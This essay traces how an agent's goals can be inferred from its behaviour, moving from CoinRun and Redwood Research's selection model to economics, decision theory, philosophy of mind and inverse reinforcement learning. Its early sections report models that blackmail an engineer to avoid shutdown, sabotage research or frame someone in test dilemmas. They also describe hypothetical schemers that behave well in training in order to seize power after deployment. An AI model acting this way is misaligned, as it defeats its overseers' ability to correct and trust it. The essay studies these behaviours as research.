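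The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example from CoinRun to explain how an AI system can acquire unintended goals. It distinguishes this case from *goal misspecification*, in which developers reward the wrong thing. The CoinRun researchers rewarded what they intended to reward.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

The CoinRun agent could hardly have been pursuing reward itself, since nothing on its screen represented its reward. A more capable system may know that it is in training and have a good idea of how its developers score it. Some researchers expect such a system to end up wanting reward for its own sake. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming this. He holds that reward strengthens some patterns of computation in the network and weakens others, and that the finished system need not want reward at all.

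In their December 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, try to put these positions into one framework. They start from *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the system that influence its behaviour, such as one that makes a robot grab any rubbish it sees. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training gives that pattern more influence over the robot's behaviour. A *motivation* is a cognitive pattern that favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome. They predict that a pattern will gain influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it.

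To work out which patterns those are, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for an AI system that learns to write code. Its main path runs like this:

actions → tests passed and grader's score → reward → influence after deployment → long-term results

The system's actions affect how many automated tests its code passes and what score a grading model gives it. The reward is the sum of these two numbers, and it determines which patterns still have influence when the company deploys the system. That influence then affects the world. The graph also has side branches, such as the copy of the reward in a log file. Changing the log would not change what training selects, so a system that wanted a high number in the log would do well in training only if it got that number by writing code that scored well.

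Mallen and Shlegeris find three families of motivation that this process would reward equally:

- *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something just before selection on the path, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something further along, such as power in ten years' time or a world full of paperclips. They want influence after deployment as a means to it, so they behave well in training.
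- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the grader when there is a grader, which together earn as much reward as possible.

In training, a schemer, a reward-seeker and a kludge would all write the same code, even though the schemer wants reward as a means to something else and the reward-seeker wants it for its own sake. After deployment they could behave very differently. The schemer would look for ways to gain power, while the kludge might carry on as before.

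Even "fitness-seeker" covers several objectives that training may not separate. Redwood Research's January 2026 essay *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a system that wants reward for the whole training episode from one that wants only the *return* on its current action, which is the discounted reward from that step onwards. Language models are often trained with a single reward at the end of the episode. With no discounting (γ = 1), every action's return then equals the reward for the episode, so the two systems behave alike. But the system that wants only the return on its current action has less reason to cooperate with its own later actions in a long plan.

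It is easier to tell a reward-seeker from a system that wants influence after deployment. Developers could honestly offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards, while an influence-seeker should refuse to avoid giving itself away. Redwood Research sees signs of something like reward-seeking in some current models, which is evidence against the claim that reward never becomes an objective but doesn't show that it usually becomes one.

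Training often rewards other motivations more than the one developers intend. For example, if some of the automated tests are wrong, a system that tries to write correct code will score lower than one that tries to pass every test. Training then selects against the intended motivation, though it may do so too weakly to remove it.

### Prior tendencies

If training rewards several motivations equally, other influences must determine which of them a system ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences *implicit priors* and compare the process to Bayesian inference. The text a language model first trains on is one such influence, since many models never try the tricks that would have earned them more reward. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of drives, and this would favour fitness-seekers and schemers. Pressure for speed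 might favour the drives, because they need less reasoning.

Another argument against expecting schemers is that training might turn them into systems that simply want reward. A schemer has to work out, or at least store, that reward is worth pursuing only because it serves a distant goal. Training never requires it to forgo reward when the two conflict, so it might lose the link to that goal. The keys and chests result gives some support to the idea that a means can become an end.

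A counting argument supports the other side. A huge number of long-term goals would each make a system scheme, while only a few goals count as fitness-seeking, so perhaps a system is more likely to be a schemer. One reader correctly objected that such arguments are not valid unless they include a claim about which goals neural networks tend to learn. There are far more ways to steal from a till than to leave it alone, but most cashiers don't steal. Counting goals can establish which outcome is more likely only if there is some reason to give those goals similar weight.

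Another reader asked why speed should be a prior, since slowness seems to matter only if it lowers the reward, which would make it part of selection. Mallen agreed about some cases, such as explicit penalties for long answers, but pointed out that a network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in one pass, whatever the reward.

A more serious difficulty is that the definition of a motivation fits any behaviour, because we can always say that the system wanted to do exactly what it did in each situation. Mallen and Shlegeris admit this and consider it useful, because it lets them describe simple habits and long-term plans in the same terms. But egoism became empty when its defenders defined self-interest as getting whatever one wants, and this model could become empty in the same way. It has content only when someone specifies a particular motivation and predicts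 how a system with that motivation would behave in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

Oliver Habryka praised the essay but said it left out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful systems. A system that thinks about its own aims may revise them in ways that training did not select for. Mallen has since accepted that reflection might be the dominant cause, and added that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than selection in the ancestral environment. AI systems that share memories and learn after deployment could also get many of their motivations from culture. If they do, their training history will become a poorer guide to their objectives over time.

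### When the order of training matters

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model won't help much if each step of training depends heavily on what the system has already learned. There is now some evidence that each step does, at least in small agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on a single object each and 96 on one object followed by another. Then they put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent went to. They used the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some in colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

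The agents mostly had consistent preferences among these objects, though nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

The preferences also depended on the agents' whole history. Agents continued to favour features of their first object after a second stage of training in which those features brought no reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Swapping the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict these preferences fairly well with a simple model of how preferences build up over the whole sequence, but knowing only what training last rewarded is not enough to predict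 them.

Guessing the prior tendencies without such data is risky. Two teams used neural networks, maze games and much the same training algorithm, but got opposite results. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

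### Teaching Claude why

Large language models go through many more stages of training than these agents, and nobody can test them exhaustively. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In earlier tests, some models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wanted to know where this behaviour came from and what kind of training would remove it.

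Researchers considered three possible sources of Claude's misbehaviour, which included blackmail. The training meant to make Claude harmless might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples of Claude using tools on its own, so in that unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Training the model on new stories about AIs that behave well reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail, which supports this explanation.

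For the main comparison, the researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each misbehaved in dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of the AI resisting a very similar temptation reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much material.

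Another copy learned from conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This material looked much less like the test, and there was far less of it (3 million tokens, or short pieces of text, against 85 million), but it reduced the rate just as much. On a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour, this copy did better than those trained on material nearly identical to the test.

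So two models with similar scores on one test behaved differently elsewhere, and their training predicted this better than their scores did. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

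The advice format was not enough by itself. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to agree better with the company's statement of how it should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%. We also can't tell from the results what the better model ultimately wants. It may care about the people in the dilemmas, or it may have acquired a wider collection of good habits, and in either case it would do well on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its avoidance of sabotage looks more like a habit attached to a character than a general concern about sabotage.

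### Histories as starting odds

Bayes' rule gives a history a definite place in the inference. Langosco and colleagues write the probability that an agent has reward function R, after an observer sees it follow the path τ, as

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability of the path for an agent with that reward function, and η(R) is the probability of the reward function before the observer sees anything. The observer of the two shopkeepers began with even odds because they had no better starting point. Someone who knows an agent's history can often start with more accurate odds.

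Suppose one CoinRun agent was trained with the coin always at the end, and another with coins scattered about. From experience with similar agents, an observer gives odds of 1 to 9 that the fixed-coin agent is after the coin rather than just running right, and 9 to 1 for the scattered-coin agent. The observer then watches each agent play with the coin moved. If a coin-seeker collects the moved coin 95% of the time and a right-runner collects it by accident 55% of the time, close to the baseline in the 2023 rerun, then each coin collected multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and each coin missed multiplies them by 0.05/0.45, or 1/9.

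| What the observer sees | Fixed-coin agent | Scattered-coin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 |
| 1,000 successes with the coin at the end | 1 to 9 | 9 to 1 |
| Five moved coins collected in a row | 1.7 to 1 | 138 to 1 |
| One moved coin missed | 1 to 81 | 1 to 1 |
| Three moved coins missed in a row | 1 to 6,561 | 1 to 81 |

The thousand ordinary levels don't change the observer's opinion of either agent, which still depends entirely on training history. After one missed coin, the observer is almost sure that the fixed-coin agent is a right-runner but undecided about the scattered-coin agent. After three, the scattered-coin agent is very probably a right-runner too, despite its better training.

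The prior odds assigned to each objective are the weak point of the inference. Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, even though they could train as many CoinRun agents as they liked. Human parents have only one evolutionary history, and it changes the odds only if altruistic and hedonistic parents would have had different chances of raising their children. Those chances may have been about the same if our ancestors could have had the fixed illusions Stich describes.

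## Choices when the agent's beliefs are unknown

Few observers know an agent's history as well as the CoinRun researchers did. Economists often know only what a shopper bought and what it cost. They long filled this gap by assuming a motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists before about 1900 largely agreed that people choose whatever will give them the most pleasure, a view that applied Bentham's hedonism to economics. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so economists should use only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" by defining preferences in terms of choices. By his definition, a customer who takes tea when she could have had coffee for the same money prefers tea, whatever her thoughts or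 feelings.

### Consistent purchases

Economists call this approach *revealed preference*. If a customer buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was strictly cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first more, since she could have bought the other and had money left over. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, she cannot reveal the opposite on another day. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson’s Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, recount how Houthakker extended the rule to chains of choices in 1950. In 1967 Afriat adapted it to the finite records of purchases that economists actually have.

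Suppose a loaf costs $1 and a cheese $2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. A customer buys two loaves and four cheeses in the first week, then four loaves and two cheeses in the second. She breaks the rule, because she spends $10 each week when the other week's basket would have cost only $8. If she had bought four loaves and three cheeses, then three loaves and four cheeses, she would also have spent $10 a week. But the other week's basket would have cost $11 each time, so she would not have broken the rule.

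Afriat's condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), also rules out longer cycles. A record violates it if the customer reveals that she likes basket 1 at least as much as basket 2, basket 2 at least as much as basket 3, and so on, but buys the last basket when basket 1 was strictly cheaper. Anyone who maximizes a fixed utility function that rises with quantity satisfies GARP. Afriat proved the converse, that every finite record satisfying GARP could have come from maximizing such a function.

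Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain how to construct one. Let xₜ be the basket bought at prices pₜ, and let p·x be the cost of basket x at prices p. If the record satisfies GARP, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all the purchases. For the consistent customer, we can set both u's to 10 and both λ's to 1. Her utility from b loaves and c cheeses is then the smaller of b + 2c and 2b + c, which is 10 for both of her baskets. The function would fit her two purchases equally well if we raised the first u to 10.5, which makes her prefer the first week's basket, or raised the second u instead, which makes her prefer the other.

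A consistent record therefore shows only that the customer bought as if she were maximizing something. Even this conclusion requires the assumption that some small change in her basket could always make her better off. Without it, every record fits a customer who is indifferent between all baskets.

An inconsistent record doesn't prove that she is irrational, either. The first customer bought more of whichever food was more expensive, perhaps because she takes a high price as a sign of quality. Or she may be shopping for several people. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that household purchases often fail tests that treat the household as a single agent, and that economists have turned to models in which household members bargain.

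People also usually buy things as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference will depend on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If she chooses the wood, we learn little about which of these she wants.

### Sen's objection

Sen (1977) argued in *Rational Fools* that people's choices have too many kinds of motive for one ranking to represent them all. If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel sick, you are acting from what he called *sympathy*, and your own welfare is involved. If hearing about it leaves you feeling no worse but you try to stop it because it is wrong, you are acting from *commitment*, and may knowingly choose what is worse for you. A line quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) describes choice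 as a possible compromise among several considerations, "of which personal welfare may be just one".

Economists had given each person a single preference ordering and used it to represent her interests, her welfare, her view of what ought to be done and her actual choices. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen says a person with no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool". An honest shopkeeper has a use for them, since he thinks he ought to give correct change and knows he would be richer if he didn't.

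Social norms can make even the consistency test misleading. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory treats consistency as a property of choices alone, with no reference to motives. In one of Sen's examples, a guest offered the last apple in a bowl politely declines it, but when there are two apples, she takes one. She has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which looks inconsistent until we know that she thinks it rude to take the last one. An economist could restore consistency by counting "the last apple" and "an apple with another left" as different goods. But that requires knowing something about her motives, namely that this difference matters to her and that, say, the colour of the bowl doesn't.

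Sen thought that the word "reveal" in "revealed preference" implies a state of mind behind the choice. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* points out that a choice may not express that state, because one of a person's preferences may be to conceal the others. For example, a buyer who loves a rug may walk out of the shop to bring the price down.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied in 2008 by defending what they called "mindless economics". They argued that the content of an economic theory is what it predicts about choices. Evidence about people's minds is therefore useful to economics only if it leads to a new prediction, which further choices can test. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants economists to describe the mind for its own sake. An economist predicting next month's bread sales, for example, doesn't need to know whether customers eat the bread or give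 it away.

The reply is weaker when the prediction concerns a new situation. Suppose two customers buy bottled water every week, one because she likes the taste and the other because he thinks the tap water is contaminated. Their purchases are identical until the city publishes a test showing that the tap water is clean, when he stops buying. Gul and Pesendorfer could say that the difference has now shown up in choices, as they said any real difference would. But an economist who had asked him about the tap water could have predicted that he would stop.

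The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most economists never followed Samuelson in giving up mental states, and that Samuelson himself may have changed his mind. The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks that preferences in economics are dispositions to choose, rather than patterns of behaviour or mental states, and that these dispositions depend on beliefs and can have many different causes. This explains why economists can use the concept without agreeing on what it refers to. It also means that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing, or assuming, what the chooser believed.

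### A ticket for a ham

Suppose a customer will pay up to $2 for a ticket that wins her a ham if it rains on Sunday. If we measure utility in dollars, the ticket's expected utility is the probability she gives to rain multiplied by the value she puts on the ham. She may think rain has a 20% chance and value the ham at $10, or think it has a 50% chance and value the ham at $4. Both give an expected utility of $2, so we can't tell from the price she will pay which is true.

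Suppose an agent will pay up to $2 for a ticket that wins her a ham if it rains. She might value the ham at $10 and think the chance of rain is one in five, or value it at $4 and think rain is as likely as not. The difference matters as soon as her beliefs change. If a new forecast convinces her that it will rain, she should pay up to $10 for the ticket in the first case but only $4 in the second. An observer could try to tell the two cases apart by offering to sell her the ham outright. If she will pay at most $4, she seems to value the ham at $4 and to think rain is as likely as not.

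Leonard Savage turned this idea into a general theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described a choice in terms of *states*, which are ways the world might turn out, *consequences*, which are what the agent ends up with, and *acts*, which assign a consequence to each state. The ticket is an act that gives the customer a ham in the rainy state and nothing in the dry one. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, there are a probability p and a utility function u such that she weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

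Σ p(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) u(g(s))

where the sum runs over all states s. There is only one such p, and u is fixed except for its zero point and its unit. So it looks as though a rich enough set of choices will reveal both what she believes and what she wants.

But the utility function in this formula depends only on the consequence, so the formula assumes that a ham is worth the same to her in the rain as in the sun. Without that assumption, offering her the ham outright is not enough to separate her beliefs from her preferences. The table shows the most she would pay under each of three hypotheses.

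| Chance of rain | Value of ham if wet | Value of ham if dry | Ticket for a ham if wet | Ticket for a ham if dry | Ham outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first and third customers make the same choices but have different beliefs. The third thinks rain is unlikely but would particularly enjoy a ham if rain kept her indoors.

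Tickets that pay money might seem to solve the problem, but they do so only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. If she sells ice cream for a living, she will be poorer on a wet Sunday and a dollar will mean more to her. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, sets out the general case. Take an agent with probabilities pᵢ and utility u, and choose any other probabilities qᵢ that are all above zero. Then let the value of consequence x in state i be

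vᵢ(x) = (pᵢ / qᵢ) u(x)

Since qᵢvᵢ(x) equals pᵢu(x), every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions, and an observer cannot tell them apart from the agent's choices between acts. In the ham example, p is 0.5 in both states, while q is 0.2 for rain and 0.8 for dry weather. Everything, including money, is therefore worth 2.5 times as much under v as under u in the rain, and 0.625 times as much in dry weather.

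Savage's uniqueness result holds only among descriptions in which value doesn't vary with the state. Baccelli points out that we could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms and explain all the differences in their behaviour by what they value in each state. Stricter axioms of the same kind would not help, because no condition on preferences among acts can express the assumption that value is constant across states.

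We can infer more about the agent's desires than about her beliefs. Multiplying every value in a state by the same positive number doesn't change their order or the relative sizes of the differences between them. Her choices therefore still show that she prefers ham to cheese on a wet day, and how strong that preference is compared with her preference for cheese over bread. The exception is a state that has no influence on her choices. She may be certain it won't happen, or she may not care what she gets if it does. For example, a landlord who never repairs the fire escape may think a fire is impossible, or he may not care what happens to his tenants in one. He spends the same amount either way, but we would blame him very differently.

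In 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage. He described a man who loves his wife and has learned that she needs an operation she has a 50% chance of surviving. Given a choice between winning $100 if she lives and winning $100 if a coin lands heads, the man bets on his wife, because the money would be almost worthless to him if she died. If the money is worth three times as much to him when she lives, he will bet like someone who values it equally either way and thinks she has a 75% chance of surviving. Savage suggested describing consequences more fully, so that having $100 as a widower is a different consequence from having $100 with one's wife alive. But under his theory, the man must then have preferences about acts that make him a widower in the state where his wife survives, and no one could offer him such an act.

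The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges that another description may better fit an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms, but suggests that Savage's description is usually the best explanation of her preferences. That seems right for small bets on a coin toss. For the husband in Aumann's example, the best explanation is obviously that he wants his wife to live, but his bets don't show this, and we know it only from what we know about husbands in general.

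### Interpreting a stranger

In his 1973 essay *Radical Interpretation*, Donald Davidson considered someone trying to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. The speaker says a few words whenever it rains, and the interpreter can tell that he thinks they are true. But he thinks so partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what he believes about the weather, so the interpreter has one observation and two unknowns. Someone inferring an agent's objectives from a choice has the same problem when the agent's beliefs are unknown.

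Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the stranger is mostly consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right about the world. This provisionally fixes the stranger's beliefs, so the interpreter can work out what his words mean. Davidson thought charity was necessary because a creature whose supposed beliefs were mostly false and incoherent would have no beliefs at all. He took a similar view of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Preferences* describes his comparison with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a number for length meant, and Davidson held that we must likewise interpret "preferred to" so that it is transitive.

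In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to find out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis required the answer to satisfy several constraints at once. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is Lewis's version of charity, by which Karl should believe and want roughly what we would have if we had lived his life. Karl can therefore have false beliefs. If he grew up among people who thought the earth was flat, we should expect him to think so too.

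Lewis's version would help with the ham because it uses the customer's history to infer beliefs that her choices alone don't reveal. If she has read a forecast giving a 50% chance of rain and has no other information, we should assume that she believes it. Her bids then suggest that the ham is worth 4 to her whether or not it rains.

The principle of charity assumes that an agent has sensible beliefs and ordinary desires. Without it, we could suppose that a shopkeeper gives correct change because he wants to go bankrupt and believes that honesty drives customers away. This explanation fits every sale he has made. Charity rules it out because he sees the same customers return every week, so he has no reason to believe this, and because hardly anyone wants to be ruined. Charity doesn't help us choose between a shopkeeper who values honesty and one who is honest because it is good for business,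 since both have sensible beliefs and ordinary desires.

Charity can also mislead. An interpreter who expects strangers to want what he would want will tend to attribute his own values to them, and he cannot confirm from their behaviour alone that his standards are right. He also assumes that they act sensibly on their beliefs and desires, which people often fail to do.

### The intentional stance

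Daniel Dennett used a similar method for animals and machines as well as people. To predict a chess computer's move, we could study its circuits or its program, but it is far quicker to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. Dennett called this *the intentional stance*. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us predict how bears might act as the climate changes, even if bears never think this.

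According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, because there is nothing more to having them. He thought the patterns we find this way are real, and that someone who ignored them would miss something about the world. But two interpretations might occasionally predict its behaviour equally well, and he thought no further fact would then make one of them right. Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

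Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, think that beliefs and desires are internal states that cause an agent's behaviour. If two interpretations fit everything an agent would ever do, one may still be true and the other false because of a fact about those states that the observer has missed. Lewis was closer to Dennett about what fixes Karl's attitudes, but more optimistic that it would settle on a single interpretation. He held that finding two perfect but conflicting interpretations of Karl would only prove that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

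The two sides disagree less often than one might expect. Both can say that there is a fact about whether a shopkeeper is honest or merely commercial, because the two kinds would treat a tourist differently, and on Dennett's view what an agent *would* do matters as well as what it has done. Both can also say that the ham customer's beliefs show in more than her bets. She might leave her umbrella at home or look surprised when it rains, and neither is a choice between Savage's acts. Whichever view is correct, an observer who has seen only her bets should look at her other behaviour too.

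The two views differ for simple agents. We could describe the agent that ran past the coin as wanting to go right, or as wanting the coin and believing that coins are always at the end. Someone who thinks there are hidden facts about beliefs and desires will want to know which of these the network represents. Dennett would ask which description better predicts what the agent does in new levels, and if they did equally well, he would not ask which was true. His answer seems more sensible for a network trained on one video game, because we have little reason to expect it to store beliefs and desires separately. It is less satisfying for the man at his wife's bedside, who surely either expects her to live or doesn't.

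### Two world models that fit the same data

Bellot and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ask how far an observer can predict an AI system in a new situation when the observer has seen only its behaviour and the results. They make the problem easier with three assumptions:

- The system acts as if it had a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses whatever that model says will bring the highest expected utility.
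- It is *grounded*, which means that it correctly predicts the effect of each of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.
- The observer can see the system's utility in the data, and so already knows its objective.

In one example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B. The utility Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell them apart beforehand. Two of the types naturally have blood pressure at a level labelled Z = 1. One of these two does well on A, and both do well on B. Of the other three types, one does well on A and a different one does well on B. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B.

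Suppose the hospital now uses the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at Z = 1. The data show how the first two types respond at that level, but not how the other three would. In one world model, fixing the blood pressure makes A fail for all three and B work for two. In another, it makes A work for all three and B fail. Both models fit the data perfectly, and an AI with either model would have prescribed B before the second drug was introduced.

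| Situation | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Blood pressure fixed, range over all models that fit | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

An AI with the first model will prescribe B to the new patients, and one with the second will prescribe A. Both have the same objective, and the observer knows what it is but still can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

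Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If there is no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision a when there is some other decision b such that

E_b[Y | z] P_b(z) > E_a[Y | z] P_a(z) + 1 − P_a(z)

P_b(z) is the probability that Z already had the value z when the AI chose b, and E_b[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the lowest average utility b could have in the new situation, assuming a utility of 0 for everyone whose response is unknown. The right side is the highest average utility a could have, assuming 1 instead of 0. If the left side is larger, no world model that fits the data could lead the AI to choose a. If the condition fails for every b, there are two models that fit the data but differ on whether the AI would choose a.

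For the hospital, B's worst case is 0.4 and A's best case is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. B's best case is 1.0, so the observer can't rule out B either. The condition is easier to meet when the new situation resembles the old one. If the treatments kept the same success rates at Z = 1 but more than two thirds of patients had that blood pressure naturally, the observer could rule out A.

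Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range further if the AI is grounded in all of them. But if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule anything out. Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs about the old environment be slightly wrong, B's worst result went from 0.4 below A's best to 0.55 below it.

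An observer cannot answer some questions about an AI's beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if, according to the AI's own world model, the person affected would have had the same expected utility if they had belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with a world model in which the AI's decisions are fair, so an observer could never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI meant to be unfair. Its beliefs about how much harm it causes are easier to estimate, because behaviour puts some limits on them.

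These are limits on certainty, like Kant's point about hidden self-love. The theorem treats every world model that fits equally, including one in which a blood pressure drug reverses the effects of both treatments for most of the patients whose response is unknown. A doctor would think some of these models much more likely than others, and so might an observer who knew what the AI was trained on. That observer could often predict well even when the theorem allows no guarantee.

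The assumption that the observer can see the AI's utility is harder to drop. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has formed its own idea of a patient's health and pursues that instead of Y. If we know nothing about how the two are related, we can infer nothing from its behaviour about what it will do in the new situation. If we can assume that the AI counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when Y does, we can infer something, but in the hospital example it is too little to rule out either treatment. So an observer can use these bounds only after learning a good deal about the AI's objective.

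## Reward functions that fit the same optimal behaviour

Suppose an observer knows exactly what an agent believes, and knows that these beliefs are true and that the agent always takes the best action available. Ng and Russell made roughly these assumptions in their original version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Even if the observer also sees the agent's whole policy, they usually can't identify its reward function, because a great many others would make the same policy optimal.

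Let x be the town shopkeeper's reward for a day of giving correct change, y for a day of giving short change, and z for a day of being shunned. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, giving correct change forever is worth 10x. Cheating today yields y once and z every day after, for a total value of y + 9z. Giving correct change is therefore optimal whenever 10x ≥ y + 9z.

| Shopkeeper | x | y | z | Correct change for ever | Cheating today |
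|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 10 | 14 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Enjoys cheating | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Dreads being shunned | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five shopkeepers could give correct change every day. The third enjoys cheating nine times as much as honest trade, but he would lose the shop if he cheated for even one day. The fourth gets nothing from honesty and is honest only out of fear, like the child Feinberg worried about.

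Ng and Russell proved a general version of this inequality. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the rewards of all the states, and P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities for following the policy and for always taking action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent who follows the policy. The inequality holds when no action ever leads, on average, to better states than the policy's choice does. Each comparison rules out some reward functions, and all those that remain fit the behaviour perfectly.

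A reward of zero everywhere always fits the observed behaviour, because it turns the inequality into 0 ≥ 0. An agent who doesn't care what happens may do anything, including what the observer saw. Amin and Singh point out that no further experiment can rule this out. They also show that an algorithm guaranteed to recognize indifferent agents would have to be wrong about others, since an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one who cares. They therefore require an algorithm to find the reward function only when the agent isn't indifferent. This exemption seems reasonable, since an indifferent agent who chose at random would soon do something that an agent who cares would avoid.

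They also don't require the algorithm to find the zero point or the unit of the rewards. Neither affects any choice, just as the extra 5 a day doesn't affect the commercial shopkeeper's choices.

### Picking one reward function

Many IRL methods add a rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggests choosing the one that separates the observed policy most clearly from worse ones, an approach now called *maximum margin*. For the shop, the margin is 10x − (y + 9z). If we keep all rewards between 0 and 1, the margin is largest when x is 1 and y and z are 0, which is the honest shopkeeper's reward function. But the method would choose the same function for the commercial shopkeeper and for the one who dreads being shunned, because it uses only their behaviour and they also give correct change. Its choice therefore doesn't show that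 a shopkeeper is honest.

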